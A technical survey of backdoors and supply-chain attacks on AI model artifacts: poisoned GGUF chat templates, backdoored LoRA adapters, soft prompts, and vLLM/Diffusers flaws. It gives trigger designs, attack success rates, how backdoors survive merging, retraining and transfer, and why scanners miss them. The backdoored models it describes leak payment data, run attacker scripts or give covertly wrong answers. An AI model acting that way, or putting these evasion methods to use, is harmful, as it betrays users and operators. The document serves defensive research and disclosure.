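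Leaving `trust_remote_code` off has not always stopped a repository from running its own code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, an image-model library downloaded about seven million times a month. In each case the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so a repository could pass the check and still run its code. One flaw came from a file name that the check and the loader handled differently. Another gave a repository's owner a fraction of a second to change the configuration after the check. The third included a way past the check for models already saved on the user's disk. The security company Zafran published the details on 27 July 2026, nearly three months after Hugging Face released a fix that moved the check to when the code loads. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers,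 and Hugging Face's security team acknowledged it.

That same month, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Mascellino reports that they got in through the software that processes datasets, not through model loading. Zafran's researchers concluded from both cases that people treat a repository's contents as passive data, although some can end up running as code.

### Flaws in servers that accept soft prompts and KV caches

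Two flaws in the serving program vLLM directly involve soft prompts and KV caches. Public databases give each known security flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score out of 10.

vLLM can accept prompt embeddings, the same kind of data as a soft prompt, from a user in place of text. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the server loaded these vectors without checking them enough. PyTorch had also stopped checking sparse tensors by default. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only some entries of an array, each with its position. If a position lies outside the array, expanding the tensor overwrites memory that belongs to something else. This could crash the server and might allow the sender to run code on it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164*, a sender would not even need to log in, while the severity score in OSV's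 *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) assumes a basic level of access.

Malformed numbers were enough to trigger this flaw, without pickle's ability to call functions. A format that holds only numbers removes one way to run code, but software still has to check the numbers it reads.

The second flaw affected KV caches in transit. Large services often compute a cache on one machine and use it on another, and vLLM can do this through a system called Mooncake. *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how the receiving machines unpickled data from unsecured connections that were open on every network they belonged to. Anyone who could reach one of these connections could therefore run code on the machine, and the flaw got the maximum severity score of 10. Servers that did not use Mooncake were unaffected. Averlon's *CVE-2025-29783* records a closely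 related Mooncake flaw that vLLM's developers had already fixed in version 0.8.0, but servers using Mooncake with that version were still exposed to CVE-2025-32444.

| Flaw | Software | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29783 | vLLM with Mooncake | 0.8.0 | 9.1 |
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM with Mooncake, from 0.6.5 | 0.8.5 | 10.0 |
| CVE-2025-62164 | vLLM prompt embeddings, from 0.10.2 | 0.11.1 | 8.8 |
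| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | 0.38.0 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |

### Chat templates

A chat template is a program that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens a language model receives and marks which words came from the user, the model or the operator. It is usually written in Jinja2, a small programming language for filling in text, and the serving software runs it before every reply.

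Models in the safetensors format keep the template in a separate file. GGUF, the most popular format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, stores it in the same file as the weights. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata that includes the template, a table of tensors, some padding, and the weights. Düzgün notes that programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the header points to. Unlike a safetensors file, a GGUF file can therefore carry extra bytes at the end that the model never uses.

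Changing the template changes the hash of the whole GGUF file, but users often have no official hash to compare it with. The original developers mostly publish full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed GGUF versions.

Like a soft prompt, a chat template can put something in front of the user's text that the user never sees, but the template adds readable text instead of vectors. A template is also a program, so it can add its hidden text only when the user's message meets certain conditions. A soft prompt supplies the same vectors every time, so any conditional behavior has to come from how the model processes them with the user's message.

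Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, described the attack publicly in July 2025, on behalf of the company Pillar Security. The fullest measurements come from Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. In their threat model the attacker takes somebody else's GGUF file, changes the template and uploads the result. The attacker doesn't touch the weights or the training data and has no access to the victim's computers. If T is the original template, T′ the altered one, m the conversation and π the attacker's hidden instruction, then

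T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The second line means that without the trigger, the model receives byte-for-byte the same input as it would from the clean template. A backdoored adapter cannot be dormant in this sense, because its parameters take part in the computation on every input.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and altered templates, with and without the trigger, using 500 inputs per combination. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was used with the altered template. In the other three conditions, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points on average. The errors were hard to spot.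 For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, a compromised model answered a career in medicine instead of the priesthood, which was the clean model's answer.

A second experiment measured how often the models put an attacker's web link into their answers. The attack succeeded 90% of the time for visible links, 81% for links hidden in the answer's formatting and 67% for encoded ones. The link never appeared when no backdoor was active. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests for three of the 18 models on four serving programs, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and the rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected, since each program runs the template and passes the same text to the model.

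They also tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Three models went through 3,868 runs on two standard test suites, and the results varied more:

| Model | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 34% (17% without the backdoor) |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | lowest of the three |

Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower attack success rate to the way it reasons before acting. In most failed attacks, it either focused on the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning, so the lower rate is not evidence of resistance. Defences against malicious text in emails or web pages barely helped, because the template's instruction has the same authority as the operator's own instructions. One defence cut Mistral's rate from 83% to 36%, but it also reduced the model's success on legitimate tasks to zero.

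In two demonstrations with real agent software, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials, and a coding agent inserted the attacker's script into a web application in all five. These trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show the harm a changed answer can cause when software acts on it.

A flaw in llama-cpp-python, disclosed in 2024, allowed a malicious chat template to run commands on the host computer. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do, but this fix can't stop a template from adding a sentence to the conversation, because templates are meant to add text.

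Since a template is readable text, an operator can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but the comparison raises false alarms because many organisations change templates for good reasons. They also propose looking for templates that go through the messages, test the user's words against a fixed phrase and then add a system instruction. This check would have flagged their own poisoned files, although they acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise the logic. An operator can also supply a reviewed template when starting the model, so that the software ignores the one in the file.

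An operator who relies on the template shown on the hub may be looking at the wrong one. Fogel found in 2025 that Hugging Face's page displayed the template of only the first GGUF file in a repository, so the page could show a clean template while another file contained a poisoned one. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a popular program for running GGUF models, replied that users are responsible for choosing trusted models. When Fogel and colleagues later uploaded poisoned files as a test, the files passed all of Hugging Face's security scans.

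### Poisoned templates on Hugging Face

The first large survey of GGUF templates, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* for the data company Splunk, found nothing malicious. It covered about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates and noise, Hodgkinson was left with about 50 templates worth inspecting, all of which had innocent explanations. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, so Hodgkinson's filtering probably grouped many templates that were not identical.

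By November attackers had put the idea into practice. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. The accounts advertised all five as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the model's refusals. People who want such a model usually can't get it from the original developer, so they have to trust a version uploaded by a stranger.

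Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, combined an altered template with a Windows program for remote control and password theft. The program was attached after the weights, in the part of the file that no loader reads, and could not start by itself. The template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if a user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus software and the hub's pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

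The uploader had published these two models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on the 26th. An operator who inspected a model on the 25th and then accepted only that version would have avoided the altered template, but not the dormant program, which was in the file from the start.

The other three models, identical copies of a small Qwen model, targeted agents. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The design closely matches the one Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory.

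KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German technology site, partly checks Düzgün's report. On 29 November KIberblick queried Hugging Face's records and found that the hub had disabled all five repositories. It also found that a file with the same SHA-256 hash as one of the malicious files was still available from Ollama, another distribution site, where it had 173 downloads. Hugging Face's action supports Düzgün's finding but isn't an independent analysis of the malware. The number of infected machines is unknown. Düzgün's headline figure of more than 2,400 victims counts every download as a victim, although the text of Düzgün's report does not.

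### Trained backdoors in real use

None of these incidents involved a trained backdoor in an adapter, a soft prompt, a prefix, a KV cache or a steering vector. Ali's LoRA files come closest, but the attack used pickle. The attackers who poisoned templates changed the model's behaviour through written instructions, without training anything.

This absence is weak evidence that no such attacks exist. Suppose a survey would find a poisoned file with probability d if there were one, and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that a poisoned file exists by 1 − d. If a survey of templates would catch nine out of ten openly written attacks, an empty result cuts the odds of such an attack to a tenth of what they were. The same survey can't detect a backdoor in an adapter's numbers, so d is zero and the odds of one don't change. Düzgün's scan checked 572,184 templates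 for hidden bytes, and Hodgkinson's covered only metadata. Neither could have detected trained behaviour. Detecting it requires methods that few people have applied to files on public hubs.

Victims are also less likely to notice and report a trained backdoor. Stolen passwords lead to investigations, and malicious programs leave files and network connections investigators can find. Someone who gets a subtly wrong answer or a slanted product recommendation may not notice, and if they do, they will probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability.

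Still, such attacks probably are uncommon so far. The attackers in these cases mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer, and they could pursue all of these without training anything. Editing a template takes only a text editor, while training a backdoor takes data, computing time and some skill, and it can fail. Adapters are numerous enough to be worth poisoning, but so few people share trained caches or steering vectors that incidents would be unlikely even if those files were easy to abuse.

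The history of template attacks suggests that this could change quickly. Fogel described them in July 2025, Hodgkinson found none in a survey of models from January 2026, and by November 2026 Düzgün had found two separate accounts using them.

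## What has been shown about backdoors in adapters, and what do they survive?

Researchers have built many adapters with trained backdoors in the laboratory, for chatbots, image generators and agents that run commands, but no known attack on a model hub has used one. The strongest backdoors produce the attacker's result on more than 90% of inputs containing the trigger and on very few others. Results vary much more when a user merges the adapter with another, retrains it or loads it on a different model, with nearly all of the backdoor remaining in some tests and almost none in others.

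### Chatbots and agents

*The Philosopher's Stone*, which Dong, Xue and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, is an early and detailed demonstration of backdoored adapters. Most of the models it tested date from 2023, so its exact success rates are out of date. It assumes an attacker who owns one consumer graphics card and publishes an attractive adapter. The attacker can't see users' messages or control how they run the model, but can guess what they will ask. People who download a medical adapter, for example, will ask about medicines. The trigger can therefore be a request that users type on their own, with no secret code word and no further action by the attacker.

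In the first case study, a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters operated a computer's command line through LangChain, a framework that passes a model's commands to other programs. When a user asked the agent to install a particular common program, the backdoor was meant to make it download and run the attacker's script instead (a harmless one in this study). Because real users would word the request in different ways, Dong and colleagues had another model rephrase it 100 times. With the most effective adapter, the agent wrote the attacker's download command in 99% of these trials, and in 86% the command would have run. The agent never wrote the command in response to 100 unrelated requests.

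The attack was less successful in the second case study, where the agent was meant to send a phishing email from the user's account. A simple version succeeded at most 63% of the time, and the method that had worked best on the command line failed. Dong and colleagues suspect that the email tool's long instructions interfered. Success with one tool therefore doesn't reliably predict success with another.

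Adapters have also spread false information in tests. Adapters for the 6-billion-parameter model ChatGLM2 recommended an invented drug in more than 92.5% of answers to triggering questions. Adapters for LLaMA inserted a phishing link into their answers, nearly every time in the most successful attacks.

The infected models showed little sign of the backdoor in ordinary use. On questions without the trigger, the planted text appeared in fewer than 1% of answers in every setting, and in fewer than 0.2% on average. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most four percentage points. Thirty volunteers who compared answers from infected and clean models slightly preferred the infected ones, which scored 0.58 to 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means equal quality.

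In their 2025 paper *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues used newer models and assumed a more efficient attacker, who trains one adapter containing only a backdoor and merges it into useful adapters that other people have shared. Each additional victim adapter takes almost no extra work, and the attacker doesn't need training data for the adapter's advertised skill. They tested backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse to help. The table gives results for the merging method they recommend, averaged over the three behaviours and several types of adapter. The rows for Llama and Mistral are not directly comparable because the triggers were arranged differently for the two models.

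| Base model | Advertised skill | Score, clean adapter | Score, infected adapter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common-sense questions | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Common-sense questions | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
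| Mistral-7B | Programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

Both programming adapters lost more than a fifth of their score, so Liu and colleagues' description of the merge as seamless fits the question-answering rows better than the programming ones. A user who had the original adapter could notice such a loss, but someone with only the infected copy would have nothing to compare it with. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, attack success rates were around 97%. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between rows mean little.

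### Image generators

Image-making hobbyists combine adapters more freely than chatbot users do, and two papers from 2026 describe attacks that exploit this habit. The first, *When LoRA Betrays*, describes MasqLoRA, an adapter that makes an image model produce a fixed picture when the prompt contains the trigger. The paper reports that the attack succeeds 99.8% of the time and that the model's behaviour is otherwise indistinguishable from the clean model's.

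The second, *Customization under Fire*, examines the whole route from upload to reuse. The attacker copies a popular paid adapter and offers a poisoned "free version" that looks the same, without knowing which base model people will use or what else they will merge with the adapter. In one form of the attack, victims trigger the backdoor themselves by using an ordinary word, and their pictures then contain a brand's logo or a phishing message. In the other, only someone with a secret key can make the adapter produce sexual or violent images, so the attacker can distribute a forbidden capability in a file that looks harmless.

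The paper tested both forms on five adapters in each of four scenarios, using 500 images per setting. GPT-4o judged the images and people checked its decisions. Attack success rates ranged from 84.8% to 100%, averaging about 93%. On prompts without the trigger, the unwanted content appeared in at most 4% of images. A clean adapter already produced the logo in about 2% of images, so a stray logo would not prove tampering.

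Many image adapters come with an activation word that users add to their prompts to get the advertised style. For one poisoned adapter, the phishing trigger worked in 10.8% of images without this word and in 97.8% with it. A tester who leaves out the activation word would see a much weaker attack than an ordinary user would.

### Merging adapters and running several at once

Software can combine two adapters in more than one way. Write each adapter's update as BA, as before, and leave out the scaling constants. The exact combination keeps both updates intact:

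W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

A cruder method adds the matrices first and multiplies afterwards:

W₀ + (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter and can disturb the behavior of both. The exact combination gives the same output as running both adapters side by side, so testing either setup also tests the other. Adapters don't mix on a server that stores hundreds of them but applies only one to each request.

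*LoRATK* tests what happens when a backdoored adapter is merged with a task adapter. Before merging, the backdoors worked almost every time. After a plain merge with a common-sense adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 55%, but it varied widely by backdoor. The one that made the model comply with harmful requests still worked 98% of the time, while the one for refusals dropped to 41% and the one for insults to 28%. With medical and programming adapters, the averages after a plain merge were 85% and 96%. Merging therefore weakens some backdoors a great deal and leaves others almost untouched, and a user who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't tell how much merging has weakened it.

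Liu and colleagues had used the cruder method in a first version of the work in 2024, on Llama-2-7B. They infected either a mathematics adapter or a programming adapter so that the model would insert a company's name into answers on a certain topic, then merged the infected adapter with the other, clean one. They also tried each infected adapter on Llama-2-chat, a version of the model with further training in conversation and safety. The results are now historical, but they allow a direct comparison:

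| Infected adapter | Alone on Llama-2 | Merged with a clean adapter | Moved to Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 60% |
| Programming | 85% | 55% | 15% |

Both operations weakened the backdoor without removing it. A second backdoor, which made answers about a politician more negative, also weakened but remained measurable.

For image models, *Customization under Fire* merged poisoned adapters with clean ones at different weights. One poisoned adapter's phishing backdoor worked in 88.6% of images without the activation word and 97.6% with it. After an equal merge with a clean adapter, the rates were 76% and 97.6%, so the merge did not protect people who used the style as advertised. With 1.5 times as much weight on the clean adapter, the rates fell to 29.4% and 75.2%. A backdoor for sexual images in the same poisoned adapter fell from 89% to 80% and then to 46%.

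The paper also reports that backdoors still succeed nearly 100% of the time after a poisoned adapter has been merged with others more than five times. That can't hold for every mixture, since a single merge with a heavily weighted clean adapter cut one backdoor's success rate by more than half. But people on these sites often upload their mixtures as new adapters, so even a weakened backdoor can reach users who have never heard of the original file.

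Users can also lower an adapter's strength without merging anything. In three of the four image scenarios, raising one adapter's strength from half to full took the attack success rate from near zero to roughly 90%. Lowering the strength is still a poor defence, because it also weakens the style the user wanted, and because the effect of half strength varies with how large the adapter's author chose to make its weights.

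Liu and colleagues also tested merging as a defence. One approach merges every downloaded adapter with a "safety" adapter trained to make a model less harmful. In the 2025 tests this lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 90.6% for a medical adapter, and only to 98.5% for a programming one. Its inventors designed it to reduce openly toxic output, not to remove backdoors. In 2024 Liu and colleagues had tried a more specific defensive adapter, trained on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger. It reduced the rate at which the company's name was inserted from 92.5% to 75%, and further with more training data, without harming performance in mathematics. This defence is of limited use because it requires knowing the trigger, and a defender who knows it can stop using the adapter.

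### A different version of the base model

Moving an adapter to a fine-tuned relative of its base model is algebraically another merge. If fine-tuning changed the base weights W₀ by D, adding the adapter's update BA gives the relative effective weights of W₀ + D + BA. BA stays the same, but the adapter's author may never have tested it with D.

In the Llama-2 tests, the adapter that kept its useful skill also had the backdoor that worked more often. The infected mathematics adapter still improved Llama-2-chat's mathematics, and its backdoor still worked 60% of the time. The programming adapter made Llama-2-chat worse at programming, and its backdoor's success rate fell to 15%. Most users would have discarded the programming adapter as useless. Two adapters are far too few to establish a general pattern, but if there is one, the adapters users keep after moving them to another model are also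 the ones most likely to have working backdoors.

Dong and colleagues tested twelve combinations, fusing infected adapters with four fine-tuned relatives of LLaMA (Guanaco, Vicuna, Alpaca and LongForm) at three sizes each. A simple backdoor that had worked nearly every time on the original model worked at most about 2% of the time at the smallest size. At the largest size, its success rate ranged from 0% to 91.7%, depending on the relative. A second attack, which they designed with fusion in mind, succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time in all twelve combinations. An operator therefore can't rely on changing the base model to break a backdoor, because the attacker may have prepared for the change.

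Hobbyists share many fine-tuned versions of the same image generator and often use an adapter made on one version with another. *Customization under Fire* reports that its poisoned adapters, all made on one such version, had attack success rates of nearly 100% on others. These versions share an architecture and a common ancestor, as Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat do, so this result does not imply that a backdoor could transfer to unrelated models.

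### Further training on clean data

A cautious operator might train a downloaded adapter further on trusted data to overwrite any backdoor. Dong and colleagues tried this on three infected adapters, using clean data of the same kind as the original training set. They trained for 3,750 steps, twice as long as the original training. The backdoors still worked at a high rate, and the one designed for fusion was especially resistant. Dong and colleagues chose these three adapters for their strong backdoors, so weaker ones might fade sooner.

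Backdoors probably survive training on clean data because that data seldom contains the trigger. Training changes a model where its answers differ from the examples, and a backdoored model's answers to ordinary questions are already close to those in clean data, so the training does little to remove the hidden behaviour. The 2024 defensive adapter reduced the backdoor because its training data contained the trigger, which operators rarely know.

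Safety training of the base model doesn't prevent the attack either. Dong and colleagues report that even their simplest attack remained highly successful on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models that developers had already tested and trained against harmful behaviour. Developers train against behaviour they thought to look for, and an adapter's author can pick a behaviour that nobody tested.

### Deleting or rounding the adapter's numbers

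Pruning normally means deleting the individual numbers in a network that seem to matter least. The closest evidence in these studies comes from deleting whole groups of matrices. In 2024 Liu and colleagues did this to an infected mathematics adapter, one group at a time. Removing one of the five groups cut insertions of the company's name from 92.5% to 35%, while removing any other left the rate between 75% and 95%. Without this critical group, the adapter was as good at mathematics as a clean, complete one. In a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the critical group cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, while deleting any other left it at 100%.

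These results are the most encouraging for defenders in either version, but Liu and colleagues could identify the critical group because they knew the trigger and could measure the backdoor after each deletion. An operator who deletes the same group from every download would be assuming that all attackers store their backdoors there. Deleting it would also break some harmless adapters, since other skills may depend on those matrices. The results don't show what ordinary pruning, which removes small individual numbers, would do.

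Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Dong and colleagues trained their adapters with QLoRA, a common technique that keeps the base model quantised during training. Their high success rates show that someone can create a backdoor even when the base model is quantised. They don't show whether a finished backdoor survives when a user quantises the adapter itself or moves it from a full-precision base model to a quantised one. Rounding alters every number slightly and doesn't target the backdoor, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to remove the backdoor but spare the advertised skill.

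### Attempts to detect the backdoor

Dong and colleagues evaluated three defences. One is further training, and the other two try to detect a backdoor before anyone relies on the adapter.

One is a static scan based on singular values. Any matrix, including an adapter's update ΔW = BA, can be split into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a unit vector, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the size of each part. The largest, σ₁, is the maximum factor by which the update can stretch an input. Dong and colleagues reasoned that a strong link between a trigger and a planted answer might make σ₁ abnormal. They computed σ₁ for the query and value matrices in an early, a middle and a late layer, and compared infected adapters with clean ones from Hugging Face.

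The infected adapters formed a tight cluster, while the clean ones were spread out. But clean adapters that Dong and colleagues had trained with the same settings fell close to the infected cluster, so the scan had detected a shared training procedure rather than a backdoor. An attacker's adapter trained with different settings would fall outside the cluster, and an honest developer's adapter trained with the same settings would raise a false alarm. Any scanner that learns from examples can make the same mistake if all its malicious examples come from one laboratory.

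The other is a behavioural test that resembles fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of varied inputs. Dong and colleagues assumed that the defender knew what kind of request the attacker was targeting, but not the exact trigger. Four language models each wrote 150 test requests. In five of the six combinations of attack and model size, the planted text appeared in at most 1% of answers, about as often as it might by accident. In the sixth, it appeared in 22 of 600 answers, or 3.7%. One of the four models wrote all 22 requests that led to those answers, and their wording was close in meaning to the real trigger.

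Dong and colleagues consider this the most promising of the three defences, because a defender could rewrite the successful requests step by step until they approach the trigger. The test still depends on a good guess about the attacker's target. For example, a defender who checks for false medical advice with 600 questions about medicines would learn nothing about a backdoor in a coding task.

Liu and colleagues considered two simpler checks. A hub could reject adapters that modify an unusual combination of matrices, but they showed that an attacker can make an infected adapter match a common pattern. A monitor could also look for odd text by measuring perplexity, a score that rises when text is harder to predict. Average perplexity was 7.88 with a clean adapter and 8.16 with an infected one. Ordinary answers differ from each other by much more than that, so the gap is detectable across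 thousands of answers but too small to help judge a single one.

### Files that are harmless on their own

All the checks so far examine one adapter at a time. *From Purity to Peril*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, describes components that look harmless individually but produce a backdoor when merged. Even a perfect behavioural test of each file would miss the backdoor, because it exists only after the merge.

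This is possible because the weight updates from two adapters can be summed exactly, but the layers that process the result are non-linear, so the merged model's answers are not a blend of the answers each update would give alone. Knowing that two adapters are safe separately is good evidence that merging them is safe in most cases, since most authors aren't conspiring with anyone, but not when an attacker designed the files to be combined.

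A hub can't solve this by testing more thoroughly. A collection of 50 adapters contains 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, and users can mix each of them in any proportion. The hub also doesn't know which combinations people will use, but the person who merges the files does, and needs to test only the one that will run. If the software merges adapters in memory, as some servers do, there may be no merged file to scan, so the test has to use the running model with the same adapters at the same strengths.

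It also makes it harder to assign blame when a merged model misbehaves, because an investigator who tests each original adapter separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Good performance as evidence of safety

People download an adapter because it makes a model better at something. *JailbreakLoRA*, a 2025 paper on another attack, criticises earlier attacks for neglecting this and tries to combine its attack with strong performance on several tasks. It notes that the two aims tend to interfere with each other in training. But in most of these experiments the infected adapters performed nearly as well as the clean ones, and some performed better, so users can't rely on poor performance to reveal an attack.

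Passing a test is evidence that an adapter is clean only to the extent that clean adapters pass more often than backdoored ones. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and 95% of clean adapters and 90% of backdoored ones reach their advertised score. Passing multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.90/0.95, so an adapter that passes still has a probability of about 0.95 in 1,000 of having one. The operator learns whether the adapter is useful, but almost nothing about whether it is safe. An attacker also has more reason than most hobbyists to make the adapter good, because a high score attracts downloads.

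Making a test longer doesn't help much if it uses ordinary requests. If the trigger occurs in one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has only about a 1% chance of including it. At a million requests a day, a deployed service would receive it about ten times daily.

An operator has a slightly better chance of noticing a backdoor that activates by accident. For one group of infected adapters in *The Philosopher's Stone*, the planted text appeared in 0.11% of answers to ordinary questions. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions would produce at least one such answer about two times in three. An operator who reads the answers might notice a strange link, but it would affect the final score by at most one more wrong answer.

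### From the laboratory to a public hub

The language models in these attack experiments have 6 to 33 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the newest dates from 2024. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of attacks and defences under common conditions and found that success depends heavily on the model and doesn't change steadily with size. Attacks that edit weights directly were much less effective on modern models than on earlier ones. Earlier work had found that another kind of backdoor carried over almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models, but it failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Defences aimed at one stage of training rarely worked against attacks from another stage. Attack success rates for Llama-2 or Mistral-7B are therefore weak predictors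 of the rates for a new model, which could be higher or lower.

The papers also report poor results from each other's methods. Liu and colleagues found that the fusion attack from *The Philosopher's Stone* often damaged the adapter's advertised skill. *Customization under Fire* adapted the method from *LoRATK* to image models and got attack success rates of 0% to 4.3%, no better than the rate at which clean adapters produce the same images by chance. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, and a technique for text may not suit images. A high success rate shows that an attack can work under the conditions its inventors chose, and a low rate in another paper offers little reassurance because a determined attacker would tune the method.

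In nearly all the tests, the researchers chose the trigger and supplied it themselves, so the results don't show how often real users would type it. The 100 rephrased commands in *The Philosopher's Stone* come closer to real use, although a language model wrote them and they all asked for the same thing. These studies mainly measure how often a backdoor works once the trigger appears. The total harm also depends on how many people install the adapter, how often each of them encounters the trigger and what the model is allowed to do.

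*Customization under Fire* tested poisoned adapters on two hubs, Civitai and Liblib. Neither site detected them, and their attack success rates stayed at about 100%. According to the paper, such sites check preview images and descriptions but have no tools for finding malicious behaviour in the weights. The researchers reported the problem to both sites. The test doesn't show how many strangers would choose a poisoned adapter over the many alternatives, which is hard to study ethically because a realistic test would infect real users.

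Dong and colleagues informed Hugging Face of their findings and, on its advice, searched a public platform for reports of flaws in AI software, but found none about backdoored adapters. They also note that the trigger in their attack is fixed and works regardless of the earlier conversation, so one user reporting a strange answer may be enough for the operator to unload the adapter.

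## What has been shown about backdoors in soft prompts and prefixes?

In laboratory tests, a soft prompt of about 30 KB has made an unaltered base model give the attacker's chosen answer on nearly every input that contained the trigger. Most of these tests used small models that classify text or images. Research on "prompt backdoors" also covers two attacks that alter the base model, which are easy to confuse with attacks that place the backdoor in the prompt itself.

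In a poisoned-prompt attack, the backdoor is in the soft prompt, a non-weight artifact, and the base model is clean. Persistent and dormant base-model backdoors are instead in the weights of an altered base model. A persistent backdoor keeps working after a user trains a clean prompt for that model, while a dormant one does nothing until a user trains a prompt.

| Attack | Who has to be trustworthy | Effect of replacing the soft prompt |
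|---|---|---|
| Poisoned prompt | Whoever trained the prompt or supplied its training data | Removes the backdoor |
| Persistent base-model backdoor | Whoever supplied the base model | None |
| Dormant base-model backdoor | Whoever supplied the base model | The new prompt activates the backdoor again |

Checking the base model's hash can detect an altered model passed off as a well-known release, but not a poisoned prompt. The check doesn't help if the attacker originally published the base model, because the hash will match.

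### Poisoned prompts for text classifiers

In *PPT* (IJCAI 2022), Du, Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who trains a soft prompt for a common task and uploads it to a site such as GitHub. They tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, language models from 2018 and 2019. The prompt had 20 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 30 KB at 16-bit precision.

The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on all three models, across six datasets covering film reviews, offensive language and spam. With a clean prompt, the same trigger produced the attacker's answer at most 10.5% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than about one percentage point.

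The attack reduced accuracy more on tasks that compare two sentences. T5's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 81.4% on one of them and from 76.5% to 70.8% on another, which a user with a clean prompt for comparison would notice. BERT's perfect score on the second task also means less than it seems to, because BERT with a clean prompt was right 54.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and already gave the attacker's answer to 36% of inputs with the trigger.

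In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, with only 16 training examples per category. On five datasets, RoBERTa-large gave the attacker's answer 89% to 99% of the time and kept an accuracy of 85% to 92% on clean text. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *TrojFSP* that the attack, as defined by its equation, trains the base model's weights together with the prompt, though later papers often describe it as a backdoor in the prompt alone. A victim would receive an altered model, which a hash check would expose, so BadPrompt is poor evidence about non-weight artifacts.

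Zheng and colleagues backdoored prompts using only a handful of examples, without changing the base model. They report attack success rates above 99% with negligible loss of accuracy. In their scenario, the attacker runs a tuning service, and a customer names a public model, sends a small dataset and gets back a backdoored prompt. They argue that leaving the model untouched also makes the attack harder to detect with tools that scan base models. Their method's success rate was 9 to 48 points higher than those of earlier methods, though under the conditions it was designed for.

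None of these three attacks uses a prefix in the strict sense. Since every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, a prefix can carry any backdoor that a soft prompt can. These experiments don't test whether a prefix's extra freedom would help an attacker.

### Images and object detectors

A trained prompt for an image model can also be a border of coloured pixels that the software adds around every picture. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, put a backdoor in such a border and called the attack BadVisualPrompt. It succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in all twelve combinations of four unaltered image models and three datasets. Accuracy usually dropped by about a percentage point or less, and by 3.2 points in the worst case.

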